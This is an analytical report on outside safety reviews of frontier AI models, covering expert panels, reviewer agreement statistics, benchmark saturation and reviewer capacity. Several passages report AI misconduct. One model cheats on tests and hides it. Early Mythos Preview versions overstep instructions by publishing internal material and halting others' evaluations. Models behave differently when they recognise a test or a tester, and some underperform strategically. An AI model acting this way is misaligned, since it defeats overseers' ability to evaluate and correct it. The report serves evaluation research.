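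Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear whether the model has an advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget, and that its advantage is probably more in ranking flaws by severity and raising fewer false alarms. It also expects that if the model had been widely available, software makers would have had to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The review therefore supports Anthropic's caution more strongly than the claim of a leap in both skills.

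According to Epoch AI, some commentators rated Mythos Preview about level with GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early checkpoint, which was much weaker than the version partners received on 7 April. Epoch AI attributes AISI's later, stronger results to the April version, so AISI's first published evaluation appears to describe a weaker model than the one partners already had. AISI published the stronger results on 13 May, five weeks after the release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

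### The biology experts

More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, examined how far Mythos Preview could help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a sign of ability at the CB-1 level (known weapons), and a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of ability at the CB-2 level (novel weapons).

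The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. The experts found that the model favoured complicated approaches over simple ones that might work, stated guesses as confidently as established facts and rarely challenged flawed assumptions.

In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted critical failures, errors that would each have ruined the procedure, out of a possible 18. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the 10 who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. People who used the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. Because the groups were also small, differences of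 this size may be partly due to the conditions or to chance.

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, made a firmer comparison with people. It graded the model on an unpublished biological sequence design task that it had also given to 57 skilled people since 2018. On average, the model did better than three quarters of them, but not better than the best.

Anthropic did not visibly change the model, its safeguards or the release in response to these exercises. It judged that its existing protections kept the risk from known weapons very low. It believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even after a general release. Anthropic wrote up the exercises itself, so readers depend on its account of what the specialists thought.

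### Reviews with no visible effect on the release

An unchanged release is unsurprising when the reviewer finds little to worry about. For example, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated at a record rate in METR's tests and tried to hide it. OpenAI still launched the model. The launch was consistent with METR's judgement that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, but the cheating had no visible consequence.

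Developers' summaries can make a review sound more conclusive than it was. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is still well below its human engineers at AI research and that METR's testing was consistent with this. But METR's tests were too easy to put an upper bound on Mythos 5's ability, so they could not confirm Anthropic's conclusion.

Outside reviewers' feedback on gpt-oss led OpenAI to change how it retrained the model to simulate misuse in testing. This could matter a great deal, because a weak simulated attack would make the worst case look milder than it is. OpenAI is the only source for this, however, and does not claim that the reviewers changed the model or the decision to publish its weights. It presents its post about this work partly as an account of how outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but gives no example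 of a release it delayed, narrowed or cancelled.

### Problems that reviews missed

Early versions of Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's 24-hour check and then caused problems inside the company. One posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions.

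The company acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. Its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where such behaviour occurs. It later changed the model by adjusting the training with these incidents in mind, but this change came from its own experience of using the model. METR's test in March could not have prevented the first internal deployment, which happened the month before.

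*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of it, though only to "low". METR had not examined the chemical and biological sections of the previous risk report and acknowledges that it lacks expertise in that area, so its review was unlikely to reveal such a gap. The gap exposed people to danger, but it is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

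### Why the published cases are a biased sample

Nobody can tell from these cases how often outside reviews succeed, because developers decide which reviews to invite and have a say in which ones the public sees. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's critique of the February risk report, but it neither used the veto nor redacted anything. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Without that permission, a developer could veto a review and the public might never learn it existed. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

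The sample also draws heavily on Anthropic and METR, because Anthropic publishes long risk reports and lets METR criticize them in public. These published criticisms don't show that Anthropic's safety arguments are weaker than its competitors', since a company that never invites a written review won't have a published list of significant issues. Even for Anthropic, readers can often read only the company's summary of an unnamed tester's findings.

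Some of the reviewers' successes also get little or no publicity. METR's list of issues with the 2025 sabotage report fell from 23 to 12 before the report came out, but readers know this only from a footnote. A developer might repair a filter after a tester's warning and never mention it. But developers have a reason to publicize the advice they took and keep quiet about the advice they ignored, so the published record could understate or overstate outside reviewers' influence.

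## How far can a panel's verdict be trusted?

A panel can reach a wrong verdict because the tests were misleading or because the reviewers misjudged the results. Adding reviewers reduces errors of judgement, up to a point, but it cannot correct for a misleading test if all the reviewers see the same results.

### What a failed attempt proves

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have used a poor prompt, too small a budget or a broken test. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. If it had given up, its score of zero would have looked like evidence that it lacked the ability.

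Even a test that works can give different results under different settings. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with an experienced researcher about which of two proposals was better 48% of the time at low reasoning effort, which is no better than guessing, and 60% of the time at maximum effort. A reviewer who had tested it only at low effort would have reported that it lacked the ability. On one group of 18 pairs, models improved by 17 percentage points when the testers removed a question that had been distracting the models.

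A model could also fail on purpose. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously.

Testers can make a failure more informative by including a task of similar difficulty that they know the model can solve, which would expose a broken set-up. They can also raise the budget until the score stops improving. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, the model's results were still improving at the budget limit.

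### Rare failures and small samples

Many reviews look for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally, such as sabotaging a task. Suppose the model does this with probability p on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

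For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.99%. Statisticians often approximate it by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
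| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically zero |

If 300 trials produce no failures, a service that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day, though the true failure rate might also be zero. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on that rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes tests made up of many similar variants of three extreme scenarios. If a model treated every variant of a scenario alike, 300 variants would amount to three independent trials, and the upper bound would be 63%. Attackers also search for prompts that break a model, so they will find failures more often than a random sample of ordinary requests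 would suggest.

### Models that recognize a test

More trials do not help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of such recognition inside six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the model's activations on the two prompts and used the resulting direction to score new prompts as more like real use or a test.

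They tried this score on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. Given one prompt of each kind, the score at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this may reflect style, since people's chats read differently from benchmark questions. But a random direction did not separate the prompts in the same way, so the result is not just a general property of the activations.

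The models rarely mentioned being tested, even when they had apparently registered it. Heidari and colleagues had another model read 3,000 answers from each of the six models, and it found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. It may have missed some cases, because it had been told to choose the lower category when in doubt. The internal score was also only weakly related to which prompts led a model to mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model. A reviewer who finds no mention of testing in a model's reasoning has therefore learned little about whether the model recognized the test.

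When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side of the direction, most of the models they tried mentioned tests more often. This is evidence that the direction affects what the models write, but not that it affects how well they behave.

According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios that tempted it to do so. OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. This awareness probably makes a model look safer in a review than it is.

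Some testers have responded by withholding a verdict. Anthropic did not publish full results for the three scenarios it ran on Haiku 4.5, because the model's output often stated that it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Those decisions were sensible, but testers could make them only because the models' output mentioned being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model has significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always verbalize it.

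### Models that recognize the tester

A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They worked mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model a logged-in user's e-mail address. They gave the model an invented or real address, a folder name, and a short memory file with the user's name and employer or occupation.

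The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans as the baseline. For each identity, Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, and responded to borderline harmful requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers. Each set-up had 100 items.

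The average effects were small. With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve a hard problem. It graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests.

Some individuals had much larger effects. Confidence fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. It was 14 points more likely to treat requests from Emily Bender, a linguist, as suspicious and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Safety researchers were only 23 of the 280 identities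 but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correction for the number of models. When they ran all 280 identities on another company's model, GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th, so a tester cannot assume that names that matter for one model will matter for another.

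The models' reasoning seldom revealed any of this. In the main experiment, mentions of a test appeared in 1.5% of trials and mentions of the user's identity in 0.84%, though only summaries of the reasoning were available. In the comparison across models, such remarks were rarer in most newer models, but the changes in behaviour remained. Anthropic reports, however, that in its own tests Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being evaluated. The rate clearly depends on the test, and no single trend holds across all tests.

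These effects would not overturn most reviews, since the study tested mild tasks and found no plainly dangerous behaviour. But reviewers of frontier models are often the kind of people the models recognize. They could repeat part of their testing under an ordinary identity and compare the results, which would take little extra work.

### How often referees agree

Outside reviewers of AI models rarely judge the same evidence independently, so there is little direct data on how often they would agree. Peer review of scientific papers provides indirect data. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

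In 2014, 166 papers completed the process. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9% of the total. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other would have rejected 50.6%. Many of the disagreements were close calls, and the rate of disagreement falls to 16.0% if decisions that a committee marked as borderline count as agreement. But on 24 papers, the two committees were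 each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Agreement was worst on rare categories. One committee chose 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, again with only 3 in common, although chance alone would have produced fewer than one. Deciding whether a model is dangerous is more like flagging a paper for ethical concerns than deciding whether to accept it, because the problem is rare and reviewers may be unsure what counts. Explicit thresholds might improve agreement.

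Journal referees also tend to agree only weakly. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They estimated the reliability of a single referee at 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.39). About a third of the variation in referees' ratings therefore reflects differences between manuscripts that referees agree on, and the rest is particular to the referee. Average agreement was 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

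The true figure may be lower. Studies of more manuscripts found less agreement among reviewers, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement. Giving the large studies more weight produced a reliability estimate of 0.23. Neither the scientific field nor hiding the authors' names made a significant difference.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that Cohen's kappa understates how much referees agree. Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree, if most of their answers fall into one category. Under a different version of the statistic, referees at a German medical journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. But the choice of statistic cannot explain the NeurIPS results, which are simple counts of decisions.

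### What referees miss

Two referees can agree because they have both overlooked the same mistake. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested for such oversights by inserting nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sending the papers to 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of the referees took part for each paper.

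Referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only a slight effect. In all three papers, the error referees detected most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

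If referees found errors independently at the rate seen in the first paper, three of them would together find 5.7 of the nine errors on average, and five would find 7.3. Real panels would probably find fewer, because referees tend to notice the same conspicuous errors.

Adding a reviewer with different expertise may help more than general training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials of ways to improve refereeing and found a benefit from adding a statistical referee, but no clear benefit from training. An AI review might gain in the same way from someone who can check the sampling in a test, or who knows the laboratory work that a model is said to explain.

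Set questions help reviewers with some tasks. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that junior referees with training and a structured tool were better than journals' usual process at spotting poorly reported trials. But reviewers who answer the same questions can still disagree about hard judgements. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, referees at least partly agreed about a manuscript's structure 72% of the time, but about its statistics only 52% of the time. A checklist could therefore ensure every reviewer asks which checkpoint the developer tested, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the developer's argument holds.

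### What a larger panel adds

Averaging several opinions cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much. If a single referee has reliability r, the average of k referees has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.34, a panel of three referees has a reliability of 0.61 (1.02 / 1.68), and a panel of five has a reliability of 0.72 (1.70 / 2.36). Reaching 0.90 would take 18 referees.

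The formula treats everything that referees have in common as correct, but they may share a mistake, and averaging does not remove it. The last column of the table shows how much a modest shared error can matter. It uses an invented split of the 0.34 that referees have in common, with 0.24 reflecting the real quality of the work and 0.10 reflecting shared error.

| Referees | Reliability if r = 0.34 | Reliability if r = 0.23 | Share of the variation in panel averages that reflects real quality, with a shared blind spot |
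|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The last column cannot exceed 0.71, no matter how many referees join the panel. The other columns show only how well the panel is predicted to agree with another panel of the same kind.

The formula can be checked against NeurIPS, where the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. These figures are close to the 0.61 that the formula predicts for three journal referees, but the match is partly luck, because the conference's reviewers may differ from journal referees. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from about 6,000 of the conference's scores that, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation was common to a paper's reviewers. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55,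 but their estimate is for single reviewers and the 0.55 is for committee averages. With r = 0.50, the formula predicts 0.75 for a panel of three, so the real committees gained much less from averaging than predicted. One possible reason is that committee members discuss the papers and adopt each other's errors.

Reviewers of a frontier model can make the same errors for several reasons. They may test the same early checkpoint, rely on the same figures from the developer, or come from a small community with similar training. If the model detected the test, every reviewer who reads the transcripts sees the same misleadingly good behaviour. Teams that build their own tests therefore provide stronger evidence than the same number of people reading one report.

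Choosing reviewers well can also improve reliability more than enlarging the panel. Bornmann and colleagues describe a system for research grants in which a few highly expert readers each assessed every proposal in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, their ratings of the researchers had a reliability of 0.88. By the formula, that implies a single-reader reliability of about 0.63, and it would take 15 ordinary referees, each with a reliability of 0.34, to match the 0.88. Researchers may be easier to rate than their proposals, but there is still a good case for having the same people review several developers' models, so that they can judge each model against comparable ones.

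### How experts judge AI safety work

TASTE, the benchmark on which Fable 5 scored 60%, is closer to AI review than a medical journal is. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and used a model to write 135 research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

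Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of a researcher outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After discussion, agreement fell slightly to 49% across all judgements, but it was 68% among those that researchers made with strong confidence.

The benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points for the expert estimate and about ten for Fable 5's result. The true margins are somewhat wider because some proposals appear in several pairs.

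The 77% therefore describes agreement on relatively clear cases, and an ordinary panel would also face unclear ones. The schedule in *TASTE* gave the researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. METR spent weeks on each of Anthropic's risk reports, and reviewers with that much time might agree more often.

The labels also do not establish which proposal was better, since they record a researcher's opinion. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about conferences, noting that two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree and both be wrong. They compared the 2014 scores with later citations, an imperfect measure of influence. They found no significant relationship among accepted papers, but rejected papers with low scores tended to have less impact than other rejected papers. If reviewers of AI models are similar, they will be better at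 identifying a weak safety case than at ranking two strong ones.

Baig and colleagues also recorded why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. The most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Another 21% of disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Better documents and more time could fix the misreadings, but careful reviewers would often still differ in expectations and priorities.

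### Ways to combine opinions

Voting is the simplest way to reach a joint verdict. If each reviewer is right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three reviewers will be right 87% of the time, and a vote of five 92%. If each reviewer were right 53% of the time, which was the rate of agreement in TASTE before discussion, a vote of five would be right 56% of the time. If reviewers tended to make the same errors, the majority would be right less often in each case.

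Voting works badly for finding faults. In the first *BMJ* paper, a referee had about a 29% chance of noticing any one major error. If referees notice errors independently, a panel of three that reports only the errors at least two members noticed would catch about 20% of them, fewer than a single referee would. The same panel would catch 64% if it reported every error that any member noticed. The NeurIPS organizers used the second committee in a similar way in 2021. They normally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, but they rejected four such papers over what they considered a fatal flaw.

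A panel that pools every objection also includes the mistaken ones, and someone has to investigate each. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how serious a wrong release decision would be. A panel can take a middle course by letting a minority of its members trigger a warning. Anthropic did this with its biology experts, treating a top rating from a third of them as a sign that a model could help with novel weapons, even though the median alone would not have revealed such a minority.

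Structured elicitation is meant to improve experts' judgements before they are combined. In the mid-twentieth-century Delphi method, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In the IDEA protocol, experts investigate and make a first estimate alone, discuss the question and then make a second private estimate, and an organizer averages the results. Because the first answers are private, a confident speaker cannot set everyone's starting point. Baig and colleagues based their procedure on similar principles, and their results support asking experts for their confidence along with a score. The results are weaker evidence for discussion, because agreement improved only among the most confident judgements.

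Published dissent is better suited to disagreements that discussion cannot resolve. Each reviewer, or each side, explains in public where it differs and why. Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who see too much agreement as a warning sign that an editor has chosen referees with the same outlook. A panel that includes a virologist and a security engineer is likely to disagree, and averaging their scores would hide what each of them knows. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. A single vote on the risk would have left out the second finding.

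Publishing dissent has drawbacks too. A developer can quote whichever opinion suits it, and reviewers may write more cautiously if their names are attached. The argument for publishing it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Reviewers could still combine these methods by first recording their own findings and confidence, then discussing them to remove misreadings, and then publishing a joint verdict with any remaining disagreements. For a negative test result, the verdict should also give the number of trials and the failure rate those trials cannot rule out.

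## Can reviewers keep up with the pace of AI development?

Reviewers can probably keep up if they examine only one or two questions about each major model. They cannot currently review every model thoroughly for every serious danger because developers give them little time, few people are qualified, models become too capable for existing tests to measure, and developers change models after the review. More money would ease the shortage of qualified people, but it would do little about models that change soon after testing.

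### Time for each model

Charnock and colleagues classify testing windows on a scale from no access before release to more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the figure in the EU's code of practice, and many windows were much shorter. AISI and the research organization Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had a relatively long window of ten business days with Opus 5.5.

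By April 2025, OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave testers to evaluate models before release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report that testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and reports that people involved complained of less thorough testing and too few resources. The Financial Times report relies on unnamed testers, and GPT-4 is an unusual baseline because it was the first model OpenAI opened to outside evaluators, but a few days is still very little time for safety testing.

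AISI set out how long its tests take in a schedule written before it changed its name in February 2025. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A standard round, in which staff adapt the tests to the model and examine some results by hand, takes one to two weeks. The most thorough round takes several weeks because it includes full red teaming by experts and sometimes trials of how much the model helps people. A tester with one week therefore has time for little more than the light round. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they may mistake a broken test for a weak model.

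Even a review of 20 business days is quick compared with a journal's. *Nature* published the refereed paper on DeepSeek-R1 about eight months after the model came out. From April to November 2026, a slightly shorter period, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, an average of about one every two months. A review at *Nature*'s pace would have ended after Anthropic had replaced the model several times.

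Drug approval can be slower still. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models but warns that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act, or even decades under badly drafted rules. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA, which aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about a year. Much of the delay before the application comes from clinical trials, which the drug company runs. An AI tester given four weeks often has to both run the tests and judge the results in that time.

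### How many reviewers the work would take

If six developers each released a new model every two months, as Anthropic did on average, there would be 36 models to review each year. If a team spent 20 working days on each model, reviewing them all for a single risk area would take 720 team-days. A team works 240 days a year, assuming 48 five-day weeks, so three full-time teams could complete these reviews.

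Charnock and colleagues presume that the EU's 20 days apply to four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, each of which needs different specialists. Reviewers may also have to repeat the tests when a developer changes a model. Several independent teams give stronger evidence than one. The amount of review work therefore multiplies with the number of risks, repeated tests and teams.

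| What reviewers cover | Team-days a year | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|
| One risk area, each model once | 720 | 3 |
| Four risk areas, each model once | 2,880 | 12 |
| Four risk areas, with one full repeat per model | 5,760 | 24 |
| The same, with two independent teams on every test | 11,520 | 48 |

If the average interval between releases were three months, every figure would fall by a third. If a repeat took half as long as the original test, the figure in the third row would be 18 teams.

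Even the figure in the first row is too low in practice, because it leaves no slack. If releases fell at random through the year, more than three models would need review simultaneously about 35% of the time, even if every review could start immediately. Six teams would be enough about 97% of the time, but on average half of them would have no model to test. Even a single developer's releases can bunch together, as Anthropic's two launches in September did.

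Twenty-four teams of five specialists would employ 120 people. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in mid-2026, but it also researches ways to make AI safer, so it could not devote all its staff and money to testing. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute but did not specify the period it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

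The US equivalent is much smaller. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has an operating budget of $15 million, which the think tank IFP considers too little for the tasks the government has given it. The centre had still completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It can also draw on evaluators from other parts of government, according to its parent agency NIST (2026), so it has more capacity than its budget alone provides. But its Frontier Assessment team was not hiring at the end of September (NIST, 2026).

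Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, thirty-six audits would cost $10.8 million to $21.6 million, which could use up the centre's whole budget. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Sexton asks for at least that much. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

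For this industry, 120 people and $100 million are not large numbers, but finding the right people is harder. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. He also says that giving auditors a million documents helps them no more than giving them nothing, since they mainly need to talk to people. A review of one question could require fewer specialists, but if he is even partly right, five people per team is too few for a full audit.

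Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract to specialist firms, and that universities could supply researchers who already have many of the technical skills. Both would increase the number of auditors, though new recruits would need training and somebody would have to coordinate them. Many of the most qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine, and a strict rule against such holdings could leave too few auditors.

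### Tests that become too easy

A test can help rule out a danger only while a model fails it. Once the model passes, reviewers know it has the ability but not how far that ability extends, as METR found with Mythos 5.

ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, became too easy for at least one model within eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Reviewers who used only the standard set-up would have underestimated the model and thought the test could still measure much more improvement.

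The problem is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest level anyone has observed. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

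S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two models score 95% and 94%. Their method counts 100 questions, which gives an index of 0.91, or very high saturation, while counting all 10,000 gives an index below 0.001, or very low saturation. When they counted every question across their sample, the benchmarks kept a similar order but only 18% stayed in the same category. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, although few people would dispute that many popular benchmarks have little room left for improvement.

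They also report that keeping the test questions private did little to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence about the secret tests that reviewers often use. The effect of a benchmark's age is also uncertain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that 54.5% of the benchmarks older than five years were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those younger than two, a difference that was not statistically significant.

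Test writers can start with harder questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 started at about that level, so a low initial score does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long. A test that every model fails completely also gives no warning that a danger is getting closer. AISI addresses this by giving partial credit or dividing a hard task into milestones, so testers can see progress before any model finishes.

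Writing such tests takes the same kind of people as reviewing models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that people who write hard questions must work at or near the limit of human ability in their field and be able to establish the right answer where experts may disagree. While they are replacing an exhausted test, they are not available to review models.

### Models that change after the review

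Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. AISI says a new test could be justified if the developer updates the model, connects it to web search, extends the amount of text it can handle or lets customers fine-tune it. A new test could also be justified if other people publish a better way to build agents or a new method of getting around safeguards, which would make the model more dangerous even though its developer has changed nothing. A developer can also change a model without renaming it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

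To keep findings current, Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track the settings and behaviour of the running service. Each certificate would specify the version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and auditors would flag or downgrade it after any material change. Similarly, aviation rules require an organization to seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

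AI developers update their products far more often than most regulated companies do, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. Reviewers will never finish if every adjustment requires one, but if the developer decides which changes do, it can avoid a review by calling an upgrade minor.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) favours ongoing audits during development and after release. Auditors would then have to filter enormous amounts of usage data automatically, which could introduce new errors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines continuous access inside companies, which could also help reviewers notice changes sooner.

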